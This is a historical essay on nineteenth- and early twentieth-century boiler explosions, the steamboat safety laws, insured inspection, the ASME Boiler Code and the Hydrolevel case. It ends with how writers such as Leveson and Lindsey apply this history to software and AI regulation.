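# Steam boiler explosions and the ASME Boiler Code as a model for AI safety standards

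## Exploding boilers, steamboat laws and insured inspection, 1816–1905

A steam boiler is a closed metal vessel in which a fire turns water into steam under pressure. In the nineteenth century boilers powered mills, factories, locomotives and ships, and their explosions killed thousands of people. Congress responded with safety laws for steamboats in 1838, 1852 and 1871. From 1866 a company in Hartford, Connecticut, sold boiler inspection together with insurance. In 1914–15 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) issued construction rules, the ASME Boiler Code, which states then made law. Writers on artificial intelligence now cite this history as a precedent for inspecting, insuring or setting standards for AI systems. Its value as a precedent depends first on what each measure required and whether it reduced explosions.

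### How boilers fail

A boiler explosion is the sudden rupture of a boiler under pressure, in which superheated water flashes to steam and throws out fragments. Pressure raises the boiling point of water, so the water in a working boiler stays liquid well above 100 °C. Marten, chief engineer of an English inspection and insurance company, described the explosion to fellow engineers in 1866 in *Records of Steam Boiler Explosions*. When a plate tears, he explained, the pressure on the water drops, the whole body of water gives up its heat as steam, and the new steam carries on the destruction. The handbook *Steam: Its Generation and Use* gives the American engineer Robert Thurston's estimate that a plain cylindrical boiler at 100 pounds per square inch stores enough energy to throw itself more than three and a half miles into the air.

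Marten had collected records of 1,046 explosions, which killed 4,076 people. He could assign no cause to 397 of them. Of the other 649, he attributed 145 to worn-out or corroded metal. He attributed 137 to excess pressure, often because someone had wedged or overweighted the safety valve, which lets steam escape above a set pressure. He attributed 125 to faulty construction or neglected repair and 119 to the collapse of internal tubes. Another 114 came mainly from low water or from scale on the plates. Water cools the plates, and where it no longer touches them, the fire overheats the iron until it weakens.

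Joints were another weak point. In a lap seam, where two plates overlap and are riveted together, cracks can grow where an inspector cannot see them, as the Grover factory explosion of 1905 later showed.

Marten thought boilers rarely burst from a sudden surge of pressure. Far more often, he thought, they had deteriorated until they could no longer hold their ordinary working pressure. If he was right, an inspector could have found signs of deterioration in most of them before they burst.

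### The steamboat laws

American steamboats suffered 233 reported explosions and 2,562 deaths between 1816, when a boiler burst aboard the *Washington*, and 1848, according to figures in *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (McGeorge and Glomsrud, 2025). The historian Louis Hunter put the deaths at about 3,270. Neither total accounts for the growth of traffic. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) does so for the western rivers by using person-miles, the total distance travelled by all passengers and crew. Passenger travel there grew from about 31 million miles in 1825 to 1.24 billion in 1851, while deaths from explosions fell from 0.60 to 0.08 per million person-miles, after peaking at 1.15 in 1830.

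States acted before the federal government, starting with Alabama, which required steamboat inspections in 1826. Five other states followed, but these laws covered only travel within each state and had almost no effect, as Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts. The federal government began with research. After the Helen McGregor blew up near Memphis in 1830, killing some 60 people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a society for the mechanical arts in Philadelphia, to study why boilers burst. Its team experimented from 1831 to 1836 and blew up test boilers in a quarry. The team disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, which then detonated, and showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. Few people on the rivers read the results, since only 500 copies were printed separately. In 1849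 the Commissioner of Patents issued 10,000 copies of a report with long abstracts of the work.

By then Congress had already passed the first Steamboat Act, in July 1838. On 25 April that year, all four boilers of the Moselle had exploded just after it left the dock at Cincinnati, killing about 150 people. The Act required federal district judges to appoint inspectors to make sure that engines and boilers were safe. Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, points out that the Act never defined "safe". It also didn't say how to inspect. The judges knew little about steam, and most people who did had a financial interest in building steamboats, which disqualified them. An inspector's only pay was a five-dollar fee from the owner of the boat he inspected. Langlois and colleagues describe the inspections as often perfunctory when they were not fraudulent.

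The 1838 Act also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. That might have deterred negligence, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

The Act of 1852 specified boiler materials and required makers to stamp iron plate according to its quality. It capped working pressure at 110 pounds per square inch and required an adequate supply of feed water and a locked safety valve that the crew could not tamper with. Every year inspectors had to carry out a hydrostatic test, in which they filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure to one and a half times the working pressure to see whether the boiler leaked or yielded. The inspectors, now paid by the government, also licensed engineers and pilots.

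The steamboat Henry Clay burned on the Hudson in July 1852, killing at least 70 people. Lindsey wrongly lists it as an explosion and ties the timing of this Act to it. The fire may well have hurried Congress, and the Act did require lifeboats and fire extinguishers, but the disaster isn't evidence about boilers.

Langlois and colleagues tested whether the laws worked by regressing the logarithm of explosions per million person-miles on time, the age of the fleet, the crowding of the boats and a variable for the later law that switches on in 1853. The 1838 Act made no detectable difference. The coefficient for the later law was −1.05, or roughly 65 per cent fewer explosions for the same travel, and deaths fell by more. When they moved the starting date to 1848 or 1850 as a check, they found no significant effect, and 1854 and 1856 produced weaker effects than 1853. They also projected the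 earlier pattern forward as if the later law had never passed. The projection for 1853 is 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles, against an actual 0.0022. For 1860 it is 0.0037 against 0.0022, a much smaller gap.

This is fairly strong evidence that the 1852 Act improved safety, but the "doctor" pump, which steamboats widely adopted in the years just before the Act, may also explain some of the improvement. Older feed pumps ran off the main drive shaft and stopped when the boat stopped, so boilers ran low on water at the dock, where most explosions happened. The doctor pump kept working when the boat stopped. A variable that switches on in 1853 cannot fully separate the law's effect from that of a pump that spread around 1850, and the economists concede that something other than regulation could have caused part of the change. They also stress that safety per mile had been improving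 since the 1820s, without any effective law.

Good rules still needed someone to enforce them. On 27 April 1865 the Sultana exploded on the Mississippi near Memphis, carrying more than 2,400 people, most of them Union soldiers released from Confederate prison camps. Estimates of the death toll range from more than 1,500 (ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*) to over 1,800 (the company history published by HSB, as the Hartford insurer is now called). Lindsey blames a poorly repaired boiler that a boilermaker patched after first refusing to do so without more extensive work. ASME says nobody ever determined the cause. The overloading and the corruption in the contracts for carrying the troops are less in doubt.

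The 1852 Act had left inspection to local officials. In 1871 Congress put those officials under a central Steamboat Inspection Service, which had uniform qualifications for inspectors and the power to make safety rules and investigate accidents. The new law also extended licensing to ships' masters, let inspectors limit passenger numbers, and updated the boiler specifications to match newer technology.

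None of this applied to boilers on land. Scientific American's November 1869 article *Boiler Explosions* estimated that there were hundreds of boilers on land for every one on the water, and judged state supervision so inefficient "as almost to amount to nothing".

### France sets standards, Britain declines

Britain and France made different choices about regulating boilers at about the same time. A British parliamentary committee looked into steamboat boilers in 1817, after a fatal explosion in London, and recommended wrought iron, inspection, testing and two safety valves, but Parliament rejected the resulting bill. France imposed standards on both marine and industrial boilers from 1823, before any had exploded there.

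Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, gives an economic reason for the difference. Britain already had thousands of boilers, so applying a standard to all of them would have been impractical, and exempting the old ones would have been unfair to buyers of new ones. France had only about 200 steam engines and could set rules before the technology spread. Politics mattered as well. British owners invoked private property, argued that any fixed rule would soon be out of date, and insisted that self-interest already made them careful. In France, the interior minister wanted to ban high-pressure engines near homes, industrialists protested, and the Academy of Sciences produced a technical standard as a compromise. The standard made boilers safer and also made them legal in the middle of cities.

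By 1828 the French rules included a formula for the thickness of the plate:

t = 0.018 d (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness in millimetres, d the boiler's diameter in centimetres and n the working pressure in atmospheres. A boiler one metre across, working at five atmospheres, needed plate 10.2 mm thick. The French factor of safety (calculated bursting pressure divided by permitted working pressure) was ten, while British engineers recommended five. The large margin allowed for years of wear, since the state's mining engineers inspected boilers only once a year and only from the outside.

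In the 1860s the two approaches performed about equally, at some six explosions a year per 10,000 boilers in each country. Then they converged. France abolished the thickness rule in 1865 and left more of the inspecting to owners' associations, while British insurers inspected a growing share of British boilers. Fressoz gives these yearly rates per 10,000 boilers for 1882–92:

| Country | Explosions | Deaths |
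|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

The British rates are shakier than the French, because Britain kept no census of boilers and insurers had to estimate the number.

Fressoz doubts French manufacturers' claim that the standards slowed industrial growth. When the government asked boiler-makers in 1860 why British boilers cost 30 to 40 per cent less, they pointed to expensive raw materials and to Britain's larger, better-equipped workshops. Fressoz even credits the thickness rule with encouraging the water-tube boiler. Wide boilers needed such heavy plate that it made sense to heat the water in narrow tubes instead. The French engineer Julien Belleville sold his water-tube boilers abroad as explosion-proof.

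### Inspection without insurance, then with it

After Britain rejected the bill, recorded deaths from stationary boilers rose from 209 in the 1840s to 486 in the 1850s and 710 in the 1860s, according to Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. The engineer William Fairbairn proposed that owners hire their own inspectors. In January 1855 he and 271 steam users around Manchester founded an association to do so, partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year for each boiler. An inspector visited regularly and wrote a report, which the owner was free to ignore.

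The association refused to sell insurance because its committee thought cover would "induce a carelessness" that deserved punishment rather than reward. This tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss is called moral hazard. Customers still wanted cover. The association's chief engineer left in 1859 to help found the first boiler insurance company, and in 1864 the association gave way and offered a financial guarantee on the boilers it inspected. By 1865 the insurance company covered more than 10,000 boilers, while the association never reached 2,000.

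*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a useful framework for asking why insurance did not simply breed the carelessness that Fairbairn's committee expected. It uses the term "net regulatory effect" for cases where insurers' loss prevention reduces harm by more than moral hazard adds. Among the tools it lists are monitoring the customer, pricing each risk separately, refusing cover or attaching conditions to it, and leaving part of the loss with the customer. Boiler insurers used all of these to some degree, and the Hartford company shows how they worked together.

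Boiler safety was a local concern in Hartford, where a boiler explosion at the Fales & Gray railway-car works killed at least 16 workers in March 1854 (*Fales & Gray Explosion Underscores Need for a Hartford Hospital*). Three years later, some young businessmen in the city formed the Polytechnic Club to discuss science in everyday life, and they often discussed boilers. They reasoned that inspection would prevent explosions, and that insurance would give owners a motive to accept inspection and the inspector a motive to do it properly. On 30 June 1866, members of the group founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company.

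Under insured inspection, the company examined a boiler before covering it and set the maximum pressure at which the owner could run it. Until the early 1880s, that pressure also helped determine the premium. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written around the company's fiftieth anniversary, gives an example from the early years. A plant with two boilers, insured for $750 each plus $2,500 on machinery and buildings, paid 1 per cent of the total, or $40 a year, at 80 pounds of pressure. The premium rose in steps to $60 at higher pressures. Inspectors returned at intervals. In one February, according to an early monthly report in Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance*, they made 180 visits and examined 332 boilers, 84 of them internally, with 18 tested by hydraulic pressure. The company could withdraw its cover if an owner would not repair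 a dangerous boiler.

Boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection, according to Fitch, and paid commissions, administration and losses out of the rest. The share could be higher in Britain, where one insurer charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and 3 shillings to insure it.

Early policies also paid out little. A $750 payment left the owner with much of the cost of a serious explosion, which kept moral hazard down. But small policies gave insurers less reason to inspect. Bartrip found that British owners took out nominal cover of perhaps £100 just to get cheap inspection, and that insurers sometimes did not inspect because they had so little to lose.

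The Hartford company's journal, *The Locomotive*, printed monthly tables of the defects its inspectors had found and a numbered list of explosions around the country. One month's table, in the January 1890 issue, listed 8,746 defects, 681 of them dangerous. The company also wrote specifications for building and maintaining boilers, known as the "Hartford standards". HSB says they were "quickly" taken up, but that seems overstated if Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* correctly dates them to 1888, 22 years after the company began. The American Boiler Manufacturers Association later adopted them under another name.

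### Did insured boilers explode less?

The clearest figures come from Britain, where, according to Fressoz, boilers inspected by insurers exploded at a rate of about 2 per 10,000 a year in the 1860s, against about 6 for all British boilers. This comparison may overstate the effect of inspection. Bartrip reports that witnesses told Parliament in 1870 that the firms paying for inspection were the safety-conscious ones, who kept their boilers in good order anyway. Fewer than one boiler in five was under independent inspection at the time, so these firms were hardly typical.

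If the insured fifth of boilers exploded at a rate of 2 and the average was 6, the rest must have exploded at about 7. By the 1880s insurers covered around half of British boilers. Had both rates stayed the same, the national average would have dropped to roughly 4.5, close to the 4.9 in the table above. The drop fits the idea that inspection made the newly insured boilers safer and did not just pick out careful owners, but better boilers could also explain it. From 1865 makers were replacing wrought iron with stronger mild steel, and in the 1870s they began to drill and rivet plates by machine. Bartrip lists better medical care, more careful managers and workers, and the Employers' Liability Act of 1880 as further possible reasons for the fall in deaths. Fressoz gives the insurers most of the credit, while Bartrip does not choose among the explanations. Inspection probably had some effect,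 given how many explosions came from slow decay, but nobody has measured that effect separately.

The inspectors' powers were limited. The chairman of one British insurer told Parliament that his company could not condemn a boiler, only decline to renew the policy, and that he knew of rejected boilers that had stayed in use, sometimes with disastrous results. Owners also disliked stopping production for an internal examination. Inspections could also miss dangers that came and went between visits, such as low water. Hartford's inspectors recorded only 412 cases of it in 1915, compared with 17,843 of internal corrosion. British trade unions stressed this weakness. They blamed misuse more than bad construction, and from 1875 they pressed for the people who tended boilers to be examined and certified, as American law already required for steamboat engineers. Parliament responded only with an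 Act of 1882 under which officials investigated explosions after they happened.

The record for the United States is poorer. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* reported in March 1881 that Hartford had counted 170 explosions in 1880, with 259 people killed and 555 injured. (ASME gives 159 explosions for that year.) In 1887 the number was 198. Without a count of boilers, these totals cannot show whether the risk per boiler was falling, but the American rate for 1882–92 was four times the British rate. Fressoz concludes that Hartford failed to attract customers and reduce risk as insurers had in Europe. His evidence is the national rate, which combines Hartford's customers with everyone else, so it is better evidence of how few boilers the company reached than of how well it inspected them.

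Many boilers were out of insurers' reach for commercial reasons. Sawmills and other woodworking plants had 47 of the 170 explosions in 1880, far more than any other group. They ran cheap machinery with little supervision, often deep in the woods. Fitch explains that travel made up a large part of the cost of inspection, and that a lone boiler in the South or West cost much more to visit than one in a northern factory town. The most dangerous boilers were therefore among the most expensive to insure properly. Railway locomotives also had an excessive accident record, and their owners mostly did without insurance. Farm engines moved from field to field. The Locomotive's list for late 1889 includes a steam threshing engine at Grand Forks, Dakota, whose boiler exploded on October 31 and killed its owner, Israel Sheppard.

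## From the Brockton explosion to the ASME Boiler Code, 1905 onwards

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Insurers seldom covered the boilers of sawmills and farms, but the Hartford company had inspected and insured this one throughout its life. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), Hartford's own account in The Locomotive, reports that a Massachusetts firm built the boiler in 1891 and that an inspector tested it hydrostatically at 150 pounds per square inch (psi) before it left the shop. It also reports that an inspector examined the inside on 28 December 1904, found no defects and pronounced the boiler safe.

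The boiler then stood idle as a spare until 19 March, when staff fired it up so they could service the factory's newer one. According to the New England Historical Society, it was rated at 90 psi and was running at 80. Just before eight the next morning, a lengthwise seam gave way. Most of the boiler flew 211 feet, part of the factory collapsed, and the ruins caught fire. The Locomotive counted 117 injured, while other accounts give 150. Engineers who studied the disaster thought only about a quarter as many people would have died if the factory had not kept naphtha, a flammable solvent, beside the boiler house.

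A crack in the hidden part of the boiler's lap seam probably caused the explosion. Such a crack starts on the surface where the two plates touch and grows outwards through the metal. It can run a long way along the joint before it breaks through anywhere, and until then it is invisible and does not leak. At the inquest, two state inspectors and three insurers' inspectors agreed that no known test could find such a crack. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but the danger was already familiar. In December 1897, American Machinist had described an explosion from a similar crack and quoted the opinion that only cutting the boiler to pieces would have revealed it.

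The district attorney charged nobody, but he put the moral blame on whoever had devised the lap-seam boiler. If inspectors could not find the flaw, the remedy was to stop making lap seams, but an insurer could not force every manufacturer in the country to do that.

### Massachusetts writes rules

Massachusetts already had boiler inspectors, and its law required a fusible plug, which melts and releases steam if the water falls too low. The plug in the Brockton boiler was intact. The state had no detailed rules for building boilers, and it did not act until after another explosion at a shoe factory, in Lynn on 6 December 1906. That explosion reportedly killed one person, but a month later the governor demanded action in his inaugural address. The legislature passed an act on boiler operation and inspection in 1907.

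The state also set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908, according to ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. (Another ASME history credits the society itself with assembling the board, in 1906.) The rules limited working pressures, with a ceiling of 25 psi for cast-iron boilers, and covered details such as plugs and rivets.

An explosion at the Morewood Lake Ice Company in Pittsfield, Massachusetts, on 29 December 1910 is a hard case for this approach, because a state inspector had approved the boiler. The company had bought it second-hand from a sawmill and used it for two or three weeks a year, during the ice harvest. The inspector examined it in the spring of 1910 and, after some changes, allowed it to run at 70 psi. On the first morning of the harvest, the safety valve began to blow with the gauge showing only 35 to 40 psi. The engineer knew the valve was set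 to 80 psi, decided it was faulty and took off its cap. But rust had clogged the fittings, and the gauge was reading far too low. The pressure rose until the boiler burst, killing 17 people.

The inspector may have been right about the boiler when he saw it, but the gauge could still become blocked later in the year, and a worker could still override the valve. The valve was also set 10 psi above the approved pressure, which suggests that nobody had compared the two. Massachusetts tightened its regulations again.

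### A national committee

Other states and cities made their own boiler rules, and a manufacturer that sold across state lines had to satisfy each of them. Charles Gorton, who chaired a society campaigning for uniform boiler laws, said he had seen a boiler with twenty-two stamps on it, one for each state standard, and joked, in a remark Brennan quotes, that the makers would have had to build an extension to fit two more.

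The proposal for a national code came from inside the industry. According to ASME, Edward Meier, who made the proposal in 1911, was president of both ASME and the Heine Boiler Company. That September the society appointed a committee under John Stevens, a consulting engineer who had served on the Massachusetts board. Its other members were Meier, two more boiler manufacturers, a steel producer, an insurance engineer and two professors.

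The draft met strong opposition. Some engineers thought it too complicated or too close to government regulation, and some manufacturers objected to limits on pressure. Several railway managers wanted different inspection requirements for their own boilers. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, wrote to ASME in 1914 to protest "propaganda for state control of boiler design" and accused the society of trying to sabotage his company.

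The committee answered its critics partly by involving more of the affected interests. It recruited an advisory committee of 17 engineers. Seven represented makers of various kinds of boiler, four came from ASME's railway sub-committee, and two represented boiler users. The others included an insurance engineer and a representative of the threshing-machine makers. All 17 approved the final rules.

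The committee also kept its demands moderate. In its covering letter, it named safe boilers as the main aim but promised to avoid hardship from "departing too widely from present practice". The California Industrial Accident Commission's *Tentative Boiler Safety Orders* (1916) reprint the letter with the full text of the code. The rules covered only stationary boilers, while the federal Interstate Commerce Commission regulated locomotives. None of the 17 advisers represented the workers who tended boilers, whereas California's drafting committees included several union men.

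The committee submitted its report in February 1915, and ASME published it that year as the 1914 edition. The committee also asked for a permanent committee to revise the rules as technology advanced, with a meeting at least every two years where anyone affected could speak. Regular revision partly addressed the old British objection that a fixed rule would soon be out of date.

### What the Code required

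The first ASME Boiler Code ran to 114 small pages. It specified the steel to be used and the tests that samples had to pass. A piece of boiler tube, for instance, had to withstand being hammered nearly flat. Every finished power boiler had to pass a hydrostatic test at one and a half times its maximum working pressure.

That maximum came from a formula for the boiler's shell:

P = (TS × t × E) ÷ (R × FS)

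Here P is the highest allowed working pressure in psi, TS the tensile strength of the steel in psi, t the thickness of the plate in inches and R the inside radius in inches. E is the efficiency of the lengthwise joint, its strength as a fraction of the solid plate's. FS is the factor of safety, which the Code set at 5 for new boilers.

The formula comes from balancing the forces between the two halves of a one-inch length of the shell, divided along its axis. The steam pushes the halves apart with a force of P × 2R. Two strips of plate, each of area t, hold them together, and each can bear at most TS × t × E before the joint breaks. Setting the forces equal gives a bursting pressure of TS × t × E ÷ R, and dividing this by the factor of safety gives the working limit.

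A boiler with a 30-inch radius and half-inch plate of 55,000 psi steel has a calculated bursting pressure of about 733 psi and a working limit of about 147 psi if its joint is 80 per cent as strong as the plate. With a joint of 70 per cent, the limit drops to about 128 psi. The Code therefore allowed a higher working pressure for better steel or a better joint, whereas the French thickness rule of 1828 had no terms for the strength of the metal or the joint, so a maker gained nothing under it by improving either.

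The Brockton boiler would have passed a check based on the formula alone. It had a 36-inch radius and 3/8-inch plate, and its steel was labelled as having a strength of 60,000 psi. With a seam efficiency of 70 per cent, a reasonable assumption for a double-riveted lap seam, the limit is 87.5 psi, and the boiler was running at 80. The calculation assumes that the joint is sound, but this one was not.

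The Code also required butt joints for the lengthwise seams of any new power boiler more than 36 inches in diameter. In a butt joint, the edges of the plates meet and strips of metal cover them on both sides. Smaller boilers could still have lap seams, but only up to 100 psi. The Brockton boiler was 72 inches in diameter, so the Code would not have allowed anyone to build a new one like it.

The Code was more lenient toward boilers already in use. A boiler with a crack along a lengthwise seam could carry no pressure, but one with a lap seam and no visible crack could stay in service. California's version raised the required factor of safety with age. For lap-seam boilers exposed to the fire, it reached 5 at fifteen to twenty years and normally rose by 0.5 every five years after that. By the same calculation as before, a 13-year-old boiler like Brockton's could legally have kept running at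 80 psi. Much of the Code's protection therefore took effect only when owners replaced their old boilers.

### From private text to law

ASME was a private society and could not compel anyone to follow its Code, so the Code became binding only where it was adopted into law. California's draft orders of 1916 show how a state could do this. One order made the Code part of the state's own rules, changing only the treatment of existing boilers and some of the appendix. Another barred new boilers without the ASME stamp, which was the maker's declaration that a boiler met the Code in every detail. An unstamped boiler was allowed only after a joint inspection by the state and a second qualified inspector, and it then needed a factor of safety of at least 6.

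California proposed to exempt boilers from the state's yearly inspection if an insurer already inspected them. The insurer would have to follow the state's rules, employ inspectors who had passed the state's examination and send in copies of their annual reports. It would also have to report immediately every boiler on which it had refused or cancelled insurance, and explain why, so the authorities would at least have known where the rejected boilers were.

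New York took a similar course. The New York State Industrial Commission's *Rules for the construction, installation, inspection and maintenance of steam boilers* (1917) use paragraph numbers that match the Code's, and they took effect six months earlier for existing boilers than for new ones. According to ASME, by about 2001, 49 of the 50 states and every Canadian province had adopted parts of the Code, which had grown to more than 16,000 pages.

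Even with a shared code, inspectors could interpret it differently. In December 1919 Carl Myers, the chief boiler inspector of Ohio, met his counterparts from other jurisdictions to discuss a joint organisation, which became the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. Myers summed up its aims as "one code, one inspector, and one stamp". An inspector commissioned by the Board checked each boiler at the factory, and the maker filed a report for a fee of 25 cents to $3. Other states could then accept the boiler without repeating the inspection. Brennan reports that by 1924, 75 manufacturers could register boilers with the Board, 338 inspectors held its commission, and 20,000 boilers carried its stamp.

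### Did explosions fall?

ASME counts more than 2,000 boiler explosions in the United States in the 1880s and about 100,000 boilers in service by 1890. That is roughly 20 explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers, in line with Fressoz's figure.

Modern figures cover more than explosions. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *The Trend of Boiler/Pressure Vessel Incidents* (1997) reports 2,612 incidents in North America in 1995 and 2,087 in 1996. An incident can be any failure caused by faulty equipment, materials or human performance, and few resemble a nineteenth-century explosion. In 1996 there was one injury for every 27 incidents, or about 77 injuries in all, whereas Hartford counted 555 in 1880 from explosions alone. Boilers clearly became much safer between those dates, since injuries fell even though the number of boilers in use grew enormously.

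It is harder to say how much of this the Code achieved, because other things changed too. Steel had begun to replace wrought iron in boiler drums before 1900, and some makers were already using butted plates, so the Code partly spread existing good practice. Welding removed the riveted seam, but the first welded drums for power boilers date from the 1930s, as does the use of X-rays to find flaws in the welds. Welding therefore cannot explain any improvement in the Code's first fifteen years.

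The spread of electric motors could also explain a fall in explosions, and is harder to rule out. A factory that bought electricity no longer needed a boiler to drive its machines, and large power stations could afford better equipment and staff than a sawmill. Fitch, writing about a year after the Code appeared, thought that electricity had not yet seriously affected boiler insurance but probably would. If he was right, electric power spread through industry while states were adopting the Code, and national explosion totals cannot separate the two effects. A better test would compare explosions per boiler in states that adopted the Code early with those in states that adopted it late.

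Fitch does offer some evidence that construction rules could work. He noticed fewer locomotive explosions within a few years after the Interstate Commerce Commission took control of the design, construction and inspection of locomotive boilers. However, those were federal rules with federal inspection, and he gives no figures.

Much of the praise for the Code comes from interested parties. ASME calls the safety record of equipment built to it "outstanding" without giving an accident rate. The historian Eugene Ferguson, in *Risk and the American Engineering Profession* (1987), knew of only one history of codes and standards that was critical rather than promotional or ceremonial. The case for the Code rests mainly on its content. It ended the construction of large lap-seam boilers, which had a known type of fault that inspection could not detect, and it bound makers who might never have given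 them up voluntarily. It could do much less about careless operation. In the 1990s the National Board still listed low water, operator error and poor maintenance as the leading causes of incidents.

### The Hydrolevel case

Once states had made the Code law, the volunteers who interpreted it had power over their competitors. In the 1960s a small company called Hydrolevel began selling a low-water fuel cutoff, a device that stops the fuel supply when a boiler's water gets too low. McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. Hydrolevel's version used a fixed probe with a short time delay, so that bubbling water would not trigger it needlessly. In early 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

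The facts come from the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for this part of the Code. The subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, was an executive vice president of Hartford Steam Boiler. The two men helped draft a letter asking ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met the Code, and worded it to get a negative answer. ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin as chairman, and he wrote the reply. The reply went out on ASME stationery, signed by a staff member who had not checked it.

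The reply warned that with a time delay there was no assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. That did not follow from the Code, which required the fuel to stop by the time the water reached the lowest visible part of the gauge glass, so a probe set high enough could comply even with a delay. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen nonetheless used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the Code.

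Hydrolevel complained, and in June 1972 ASME wrote that the Code did not prohibit time delays. The letter also "confirmed the intent" of the earlier reply and ended with a warning, suggested by James, about delays. Customers remained wary. After a newspaper article in 1974, ASME investigated, failed to discover James's part in the original letter and commended him for his forthrightness. His part became known when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, but before the trial it had sold all its assets, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

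Hartford settled, as did McDonnell & Miller's parent company. ASME continued the case and lost in the Supreme Court by six votes to three. It argued that it should not be liable for volunteers who had acted for their own benefit and without its approval. Justice Blackmun's majority opinion held ASME liable because the men had acted with its apparent authority. Customers believed the letter because it carried the society's reputation. By then 46 states had adopted the Code, so a product that seemed to violate it was at a great disadvantage. The Court reasoned that ASME was in the best position to prevent such abuses, and that if it were liable only for acts it had approved, it would have a reason to avoid finding out what its committees were doing.

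## What writers on software and AI take from the boiler history

The comparison between boilers and software goes back at least to 1992, when Nancy Leveson urged engineers in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software* to learn from the mistakes of the steam age before they repeated them. Leveson, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, was writing as computers began to control aircraft, radiotherapy machines and nuclear reactors. IEEE PSES reprinted the paper in its *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* in 2021.

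### Leveson's parallels

Leveson's account starts with James Watt, who opposed high-pressure engines because he thought the danger of explosion unacceptable. After his patent expired in 1800, other engineers soon built them. They quickly learned how steam behaves in a cylinder, but hardly anyone understood what happened in the boiler, and the higher pressures strained the old boiler designs. Engineers added safety valves and fusible plugs, but explosions kept increasing. Leveson explains that the designers didn't know enough about the causes and had relied on operators to be careful, when most operators had little training and could get more work out of an engine by disabling the safety valve.

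In her comparison, computer hardware is the engine and software is the boiler. Hardware had improved quickly, while methods for writing dependable programs lagged. She advised keeping critical programs simple until the methods caught up. She praised a shutdown system at a Canadian nuclear plant that had about 6,000 lines of code and some hardware safeguards. The system for Britain's Sizewell B reactor had 100,000 lines and combined control with emergency shutdown, although nuclear engineers normally kept the two independent. The makers of the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, had replaced its hardware interlocks with software. They put hardware back after a series of massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987.

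She gives N-version programming as an example of a safety device built without knowing what causes failures. Several teams write the same program separately, and the computer runs every version and uses the majority answer. If three versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail together only about three times in a million. If all three fail on the same difficult inputs, they will fail together about once in 1,000 runs. The technique came from hardware, where copies of a part fail at random, but programs fail because of design mistakes, which separate teams may share. Most computerised systems on commercial aircraft used the technique even though experiments had cast doubt on the assumption of independence.

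Leveson also objected to blaming operators. She points out that during the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the computer was printing alarms hours late, while the staff had minutes to decide. The Pittsfield boiler explosion of 1910, in which a clogged gauge misled the engineer, also illustrates her point.

She wanted software researchers to spend less effort on inventing tools and more on testing whether the existing ones worked. The river history offers her some support, since Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for boiler safety than federal rules. Their evidence is thin, though, because their regression shows no significant change when they date the shift to 1850, the year after the Franklin Institute's findings reached a wide audience.

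Leveson wanted the profession to set minimum levels of competence before government did. But she warned that a bad standard can require unproven methods, or let manufacturers feel that they have no duty beyond meeting it. Companies that profit from a particular technique also sometimes dominate the drafting. (McDonnell & Miller similarly helped to interpret the ASME Code against a competitor.) She preferred general criteria that leave the choice of method to competent engineers, whereas the Code sets exact formulas and tests.

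### The deaths of 1905

Leveson illustrates the harm of late standards by comparing 14 deaths from boiler explosions in Britain in 1905 with 383 in the United States. The American number is plausible. Fressoz's rate of 29 deaths a year per 10,000 boilers, applied to the roughly 100,000 boilers that ASME counts for 1890, gives about 290 deaths a year. Hartford counted 259 deaths in 1880, according to Scientific American, and the Brockton explosion alone killed 58 people in 1905.

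The British number is harder to check, but Britain had an official reporting system by then. According to a form in the 1882 Act, reproduced by the Irish Statute Book, the Board of Trade had to receive a report within 24 hours of an explosion. The report gave the number of dead and named whoever had last inspected or insured the boiler.

Leveson's totals make the gap look like 27 to 1. Fressoz's rates for 1882–92, which adjust for the number of boilers, still put it at about 12 to 1. Leveson attributes the gap to Britain finally enforcing high standards in the late nineteenth century. But Parliament had imposed no construction rules on factory boilers, and insurers did most of what enforcement there was. Her best statistic is therefore better evidence for private inspection than for regulation.

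It may also reflect differences that have little to do with inspection. Fitch, the American underwriter, blamed the much faster growth of American industry and a national habit of "hustle" in building and running boilers.

### Lindsey's case for a central regulator

Keith Lindsey's *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, published in the Washington University Law Review, applies the steamboat laws to California's SB 1047, an AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of very large AI models to assess the models' risks and to be able to shut them down completely.

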